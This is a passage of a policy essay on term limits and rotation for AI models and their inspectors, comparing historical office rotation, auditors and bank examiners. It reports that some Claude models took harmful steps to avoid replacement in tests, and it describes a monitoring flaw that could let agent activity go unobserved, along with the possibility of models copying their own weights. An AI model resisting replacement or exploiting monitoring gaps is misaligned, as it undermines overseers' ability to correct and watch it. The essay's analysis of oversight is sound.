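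Skills can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that counted letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student from the same base model was trained only on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. It then counted letters more accurately than a control student, which scored 26.6 per cent, but far less accurately than the teacher. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent, and its control scored 9.3 per cent.

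Most of these experiments used deliberately biased teachers and harmless preferences, such as a liking for owls, which are very different from a habit of turning down claims from people with back pain. Still, they suggest that a ministry worried about inherited traits should mainly avoid a successor built on the same base model, especially one trained on the old model's output.

A different base model would not help with bias that is visible in the training data. If the ministry trained the new model on the old one's decisions, and those were harsh on people with back pain, any model could learn the same harshness. Ordinary text can also carry more than numbers do. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference passed between different base models through answers to everyday questions, even after filtering. Later researchers found that people could often spot faint traces of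 the preference in the text.

### Who counts as a relative?

Applying a bar on relatives requires knowing which models are related, and a company's name is only a rough guide. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related. Companies that keep their models' weights private often don't disclose the base architecture either.

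Models that anyone can download are even harder to trace. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The two chairmen note that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also write that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of leading American models and copy their abilities. If so, a ministry that replaced an American model with a cheaper Chinese one could end up with a model partly copied from the one it had just removed.

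The formula for the minimum pool gives the number of unrelated lineages a ministry would need. If one model serves for a year and its whole lineage then waits two years, the ministry needs three (1 × 3 ÷ 1). Many companies sell models, but it would be hard to prove that any three of those models were unrelated, and the ministry would also want all three to be good enough for the job.

### Does changing supplier give a ministry independent judgment?

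Even models with no known connection make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, run by the company Hugging Face and by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 349 | 71 |
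| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed | 13% | 33% |
| Added by having the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |

On the Hugging Face questions, two otherwise average models would choose the same wrong answer about 54 per cent of the time if they shared a company and architecture, and about 40 per cent of the time if they shared neither. By this rough estimate, replacing a related model with an unrelated one removes about a third of the agreement beyond chance, so the ministry would gain some independence but most of the shared mistakes would remain.

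More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which Kim and colleagues describe as adjusting for the models' accuracy and accounting for the probability each model gives to every possible answer. A ministry will naturally choose among the most accurate models available, whose mistakes also overlap most.

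These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. An error in the answer key would also make two models look wrong in the same way when both were right. And a multiple-choice test is very different from a benefit claim, which has a long medical file and often no agreed answer.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to the ministry's work. Models rated 60 CVs for a set of jobs, and each simulated employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly picked model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of that difference is reasonable, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But an applicant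 wrongly rejected by one model can't rely on the next to correct the mistake, and a claimant who appeals after the ministry has changed supplier may be in the same position.

If the ministry kept the old model on to check the new one's decisions, the old model could pull a better successor back towards the old mistakes. Kim and colleagues also tested this kind of arrangement, using one model to mark the answers of others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes that it would have made. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever it would have got the question wrong.

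### When users want the old model back

Opposition from users can lead a company to reverse its decision to withdraw an AI system. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for trying to please.

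When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said that these customers had wanted more time to move their work and had liked the model's warmth. It had used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because it had given the newer models some of the qualities that people missed.

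The full withdrawal took much longer than the announcement might suggest:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers lose it in their custom chatbots |
| 23 October 2026 | Date set for shutting off the oldest version for software developers |
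| 14 January 2027 | Date set for removing GPT-4o from the service for software developers |

(The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and the last one from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).)

The first attempt and the last date are about 17 months apart. A campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the weights so that people could run the model without the company. If OpenAI did this, nobody could enforce a gap on GPT-4o again.

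Users complained again in November 2026, when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6. Some thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse (Blake 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). People who receive benefits are unlikely to campaign to keep the model that decides their claims, but the officials who work with it every day might, particularly if the new model slowed their work.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models themselves also resisted replacement in fictional test scenarios, taking harmful steps to avoid it when they had no other way to object.

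### When an organisation depends on the model

For a ministry, the bigger obstacle would probably be the other software it had built around the model. This was one of the worries behind the House committees' report. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models once they have become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

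In the chairmen's foreword, the years and billions refer to earlier foreign technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace. The chairmen think the same pattern is emerging in AI, but they write that replacing products derived from Chinese models "can take months of work", and that finding them is much harder than finding a piece of equipment. They were also arguing for restrictions on Chinese AI, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty.

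In one real example, the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude for classified work when it fell out with Anthropic over the contract. Anthropic wanted to limit the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. By September about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models, according to under secretary Emil Michael in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

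The Pentagon finished removing Claude in early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on BBC reporting. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems. The removal took about eight months, even though the organisation had a great deal of money and strongly wanted to get it done.

It is less clear what the Pentagon lost by the change. The technology chief of Palantir, whose military data platform had used Claude, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said some users preferred the new models. Both men had an interest in the move looking successful. But Michael also admitted that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several.

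Keeping a second model in regular use would make any gap much easier to enforce. Without one, a ministry that needed eight months to switch models would spend two-thirds of every one-year term switching.

### Retired models that stay around

Developers already impose something like a term of office. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it has said that most current models will not be retired until at least a year after release. Claude Opus 4 lasted about thirteen months, from May 2025 to June 2026, which is close to the one-year term of the Council of Ten. However, no rule requires the next model to come from a different model family.

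The short notice may even favour models from the same family. Sixty days should be enough for many customers to move to a newer Claude, but the Pentagon needed four times as long to move to other companies' models.

Companies also almost never delete retired models completely, and some of these models keep running out of public view, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026). Anthropic has promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it has released. It interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them.

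Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes a model that remains available after its retirement. The company formally retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but all paying users of its chatbot can still choose it, and software developers can ask for access. A ministry that assumed a "retired" model was no longer in use could find that its staff were still consulting it.

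Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving models, including research, the users who value them and the possibility that models have interests. People concerned about those interests disagree with one another. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to companies' practice of retiring models. *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's promise a good precedent but doubts that storing weights achieves much directly.

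A further objection, made in *On model weight preservation*, is that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself to outside computers. A model that can help build biological weapons would be a candidate for deletion, which goes further than a gap between offices. A model that decides benefit claims would probably be safe enough to store.

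Storing the old system would let an auditor test it again. Venetian auditors could examine a returning governor's accounts, but they could not send him back to retry a case with a different defendant. With the system's old weights, instructions and notes, an auditor could rerun an old claim with only the claimant's name changed and see whether the decision changed. The auditor would need to repeat the test many times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

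### What the ministry keeps

Replacing a model can waste less experience than replacing the priors did in Florence. The ministry can keep every file, note and past decision and give them all to the new model on its first day, so the handover doesn't depend on what a departing official remembers or is willing to share.

But some of what a model has learned may be in its weights. Many organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material, and they can't simply transfer the result to a different model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned customers that their fine-tuned versions would stop working when OpenAI shut off the models they were built on. Customers would then have to train a new model on the same material.

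Past decisions are some of the best material for training a successor, but training on them would also pass on the old model's habits. The ministry could let the successor look up old files without training on them, or train it only on decisions that people had checked. Either option would be less convenient than a complete handover, and probably less accurate at first.

The people who order a model replaced may not have to leave office themselves. A minister who wants fewer successful claims can give every new model instructions to that effect. He can also replace a model early if it keeps approving claims he wants refused, and say that he is preventing entrenchment. The Pentagon had its own reasons for dropping Claude, but the case shows that a customer can drop a supplier that insists on limits and continue with others.

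In that position, the minister has much the same power as the accoppiatori had when they chose which names could be drawn. Fixing replacement dates in advance would take away some of this power. So would drawing the next model by lot from a list of suitable ones, although whoever wrote the list would still have considerable influence over the result.

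## Should the people who run and inspect AI systems be rotated?

A ministry could replace its AI model every year and still keep the same people choosing the models, writing their instructions and checking their decisions. Company auditing and bank supervision have the closest existing rules for limiting how long such people stay in their jobs.

### Auditors

A company chooses and pays the accountants who audit it, so they have a reason to go easy on it to keep its business. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limits the partners who lead and review a company's audit to five years in a row. Under the rules of the US markets regulator, both must then stay off that client's audit for five years. A lead partner can't review the audit during the gap, which closes the kind of loophole that Venetian nobles found in the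 Zonta. But the accounting firm can keep the client indefinitely.

The European Union requires the audit firm to rotate as well. Regulation 537/2014, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers, normally limits a firm to ten years with a client, followed by a gap of four. The gap also applies to other members of the firm's network within the EU, much as the Florentine divieto applied to a man's relatives.

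| Who must leave | Longest service | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lead or reviewing partner, US | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other senior partners on the audit, US | 7 years | 2 years |
| Key audit partner, EU | 7 years | 3 years |
| Audit firm, EU | 10 years | 4 years |

(EU countries may let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit.)

The evidence is better for rotating partners than for rotating firms. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied corrections that Chinese auditors required companies to make before publishing their accounts. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed things that the old one had missed. In the last year, the old partner was still in charge and probably became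 stricter knowing that someone else would soon see the work.

Italy required audit firms to rotate long before the EU did. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new firms there charged less at first and more later, and that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A new partner at the same firm can ask colleagues about the client and read the firm's files, but a new firm has to start almost from the beginning.

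### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, keeps a permanent team of examiners inside each of the largest banks it supervises, those with more than $500 billion in assets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outside inspectors could work inside AI companies, describes this arrangement. The regulator normally moves the examiner in charge after about five years.

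Under a separate law, certain senior examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised, as employees or consultants, for a year after leaving the regulator. They can join a different bank immediately.

A five-year rotation may be far too slow to prevent capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the bank does. After the financial crisis, David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about what had gone wrong with supervision. Several described examiners as too deferential to the banks, and one reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. These are recollections after a disaster, but if they are roughly right, even an annual rotation would come too late.

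Changing the inspector can change the verdict. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many US banks, on a schedule fixed in advance. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The fixed schedule makes it unlikely that this happened because federal teams arrived when banks were in trouble. However, the study compares two kinds of agency, so it doesn't show that either became more lenient the longer it stayed.

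The effect of a later job in banking is less clear. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then had more need of people who understood the rules. If examiners were going easy on banks in return for jobs, one might expect more of them to leave when enforcement was lax. The finding is some evidence against this among regulators as a group, but it can't rule out favours by a particular examiner to a particular bank.

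### Inspectors inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give employee-level access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of confidential information.

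OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce test how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Most of the arrangements so far are much shorter than a bank examiner's posting:

| Arrangement | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 3 weeks | Monitoring of the AI agents Anthropic uses internally |
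| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 6 days | OpenAI models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Ongoing | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 4 months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | 6 weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment |

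(The word "ongoing" comes from a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Charnock and colleagues quote.)

An assessor is unlikely to become entrenched at OpenAI in six weeks, and has more reason to worry about whether the company will want it back. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a larger follow-up that both sides intend for early 2027, with the details still open. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and decides whether they get any extra access they request. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but it could still lose the follow-up if its report is harsh.

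A gap between terms would not remove this problem, because an assessor that wanted to return after the gap would still have to please the company. It would help to take the decision away from the company. The agreement could fix the length of each assessment in advance, and a regulator or an independent panel could choose the next assessor. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners does not hold in this respect, because a regulator decides which examiners sit in a bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself.

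Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large AI developers to have a third party audit their compliance with it every year. But the developer hires the auditor, as companies do with accountants.

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly want the assessors to get closer to the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements fall short of that. One AI safety researcher told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

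Restricting conversations between inspectors and staff is a poor substitute for rotation. It makes it harder for them to become friends, but an inspector who can't talk freely to the engineers will miss problems they could have pointed out. It would probably be better to give inspectors wide access and then make them leave.

### What a second team could see

METR's first report under the October arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why a second team might be useful. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of this evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

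Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. A later team with the same access could review the evidence and say publicly whether it agreed, without revealing any of it. If METR knew such a team was coming, it might also be more careful, as the Chinese audit partners seem to have been in their last year.

The usual objection to rotation is that newcomers don't understand the systems they inspect. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the monitoring system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, so much of that activity would probably have gone unmonitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

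But the METR employee who did this work spent only three weeks at Anthropic. A capable newcomer can evidently find serious flaws quickly, at least in a narrow area and with the company's help. Checking whether Anthropic's repairs still work a year later, after many other changes, would depend more on experience.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment for this reason, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They accept that inspectors who stay long may lose their independence. Where there are too few people to rotate, they suggest that others from the inspectors' organisation who don't work inside the company should periodically review the findings. This is cheaper than bringing in a new organisation, but the reviewers would have the same employer as the inspectors and the same wish to be invited back.

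### The hope of a job

Rotation doesn't deal with an inspector who hopes to work for the company. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), METR's disclosures for its November report show that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The disclosures used AEF-1, a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. METR answered no to the question of whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

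METR does not seem to have hidden the talks, and nothing suggests that the talks changed the report. But a US government official in the same position would normally have had to withdraw. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that affects the finances of an organisation they are negotiating a job with, unless they have a waiver.

Bak-Coleman also objects that the checklist ignores recent jobs and consulting work. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Another consulted for OpenAI and later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

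Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols. How much such a period protects independence depends on its length and on whether it covers only the company or its rivals too.

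A one-year bar, like the one for bank examiners, would probably do more in AI than it does in banking. AI companies replace their models so quickly that much of what an inspector knew about them would be out of date before he could join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that an inspector under a strict enough bar could pose less risk to a company's secrets than its own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

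The same speed makes the bar hard on the inspector. A year away from the leading companies is a long time for a young researcher, and those companies can pay far more than a nonprofit, so some good candidates would refuse the work. An evaluation organisation could make the bar easier to accept by promising departing inspectors a year of paid research, provided the money didn't come from the company they had inspected.

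Ties between organisations can matter as much as personal ones. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. No bar on individual employees would cover either relationship. This is less worrying because Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire is acting more like a contractor than an auditor the public relies on.

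### How many inspectors would be needed?

The minimum pool formula gives a rough idea of what rotation would demand. Suppose five AI companies each hosted a team of six, the size of the METR and Apollo teams:

| Rule | People needed for one company | People needed for five |
|---|---|---|
| One year inside, one year out | 12 | 60 |
| One year inside, two years out | 18 | 90 |
| Three years inside, one year out, with two people changing each year | 8 | 40 |

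Even sixty people could be hard to find, because they would need technical skill comparable to a senior researcher's and few ties to the companies. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past connections to a leading AI company would be impractical because the pool of experts is so small. AI has not yet made up for the shortage. In the investigation at OpenAI last summer, METR and Redwood Research had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

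Inspectors could spend their gaps inspecting another company, as Venetian nobles spent theirs on another council. For example, METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI could trade places every year. Thirty people could cover all five companies. Each company would get fresh inspectors, and the field would keep the inspectors' experience.

The companies would probably hate having inspectors rotate among them. The inspectors would arrive at OpenAI knowing Anthropic's latest methods, and they couldn't forget them even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement. A small group that circulated among all the companies would also become very powerful. Its members would know more about the industry than any government did, and they would depend on one another's good opinion for their next posting.

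Rotating whole organisations is even harder. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and Redwood Research have all worked inside a leading company or have agreed to. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. These seven organisations do different work, so only one or two may be qualified for some subjects. An organisation that specialises in biological risks, for example, can't take over a study of deception during training.

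US audit law makes an exception for this kind of shortage. Accounting firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners don't have to rotate their partners if the audit regulator reviews the affected audits at least every three years. AI evaluators could start the same way, with outside reviews until the field is large enough for rotation.

Bak-Coleman describes another compromise, an American rule for medical guidelines that lets a panel member with ties to a rival manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation team could likewise take advice from someone who had recently worked for the company and leave the conclusions to others.

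### Insiders who control a model

Employees can have far more power over an AI system than its inspectors do. Some can copy or change its weights, some write the instructions it follows, and others decide when to release it or whether to investigate a monitoring alarm. For example, an employee who knew about the flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring could have used it to hide what an AI agent was doing.

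Rotation suits the people who approve releases or review alarms better than it suits some others, because a successor can check their decisions and the company could replace a few of them at a time, as Venice did with the savi grandi. A new reviewer might ask why a colleague had repeatedly dismissed the same alarm. Reviewers and the teams they review would also find it harder to rely on favours from each other.

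Rotation could make access to the weights less secure, because more people would have it at some point. If six administrators alternated yearly with six others, a spy would have twelve people to bribe or threaten instead of six. The company can cancel administrators' passwords when they leave, but they will still know how the security works. It would be safer to keep the group small and require two people to approve any sensitive action, perhaps with one of the two changing regularly.

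The specialists who train the models are the hardest to rotate, because few people can do the work and much of what they know is not written down. A company that forced its best researchers to stop for a year would probably lose them to a competitor that did not, so a rule that applied to only one company would put that company at a disadvantage.

Rotation could also make new officeholders depend on those who stay longer for knowledge. If a company changed its head of safety every two years but kept the same chief executive for fifteen, each new head of safety would rely on the chief executive to explain past decisions. A board with independent members and its own records could reduce this dependence if the chief executive couldn't choose the members.

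Rotation is also different from letting an employer remove people whenever it likes. Before the November announcement, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. NPR reports that one of them was the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. All three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a safety officer who can lose his job at any time has a strong incentive not to annoy his employer. A fixed term would protect him if the company could end it early only for serious misconduct.

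### Moving between companies and government

The United States and the EU cover moves between AI companies and government mainly with general ethics rules. In the US, for a year after leaving an agency, a senior official can't try to influence it on behalf of someone else. The law also permanently bars any former official from representing others before the government on a specific case, such as a contract or investigation, in which he was substantially involved. But in most cases he can immediately take a job with the company and advise it behind the scenes.

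The EU's rules go further, requiring European Commission officials, including those in its AI Office, to report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's interests. Former senior officials normally can't lobby their old colleagues for a year after they leave.

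These rules limit influence but do little to protect secrets, which are a bigger concern in AI than in most industries. A government tester who has examined unreleased models from several companies would be valuable to any one of them, even if he never contacted his old agency. A bar like the bank examiners' would have to cover the whole industry to keep him from taking that knowledge to one of them, and governments already struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay.

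Hiring inspectors from AI companies causes a different problem. US officials normally have to stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year. This is a minor inconvenience for a large agency, but a small team of AI testers might have only one person who knows a company's systems well, because she used to work there. The rule would bar her from examining that company's next model.
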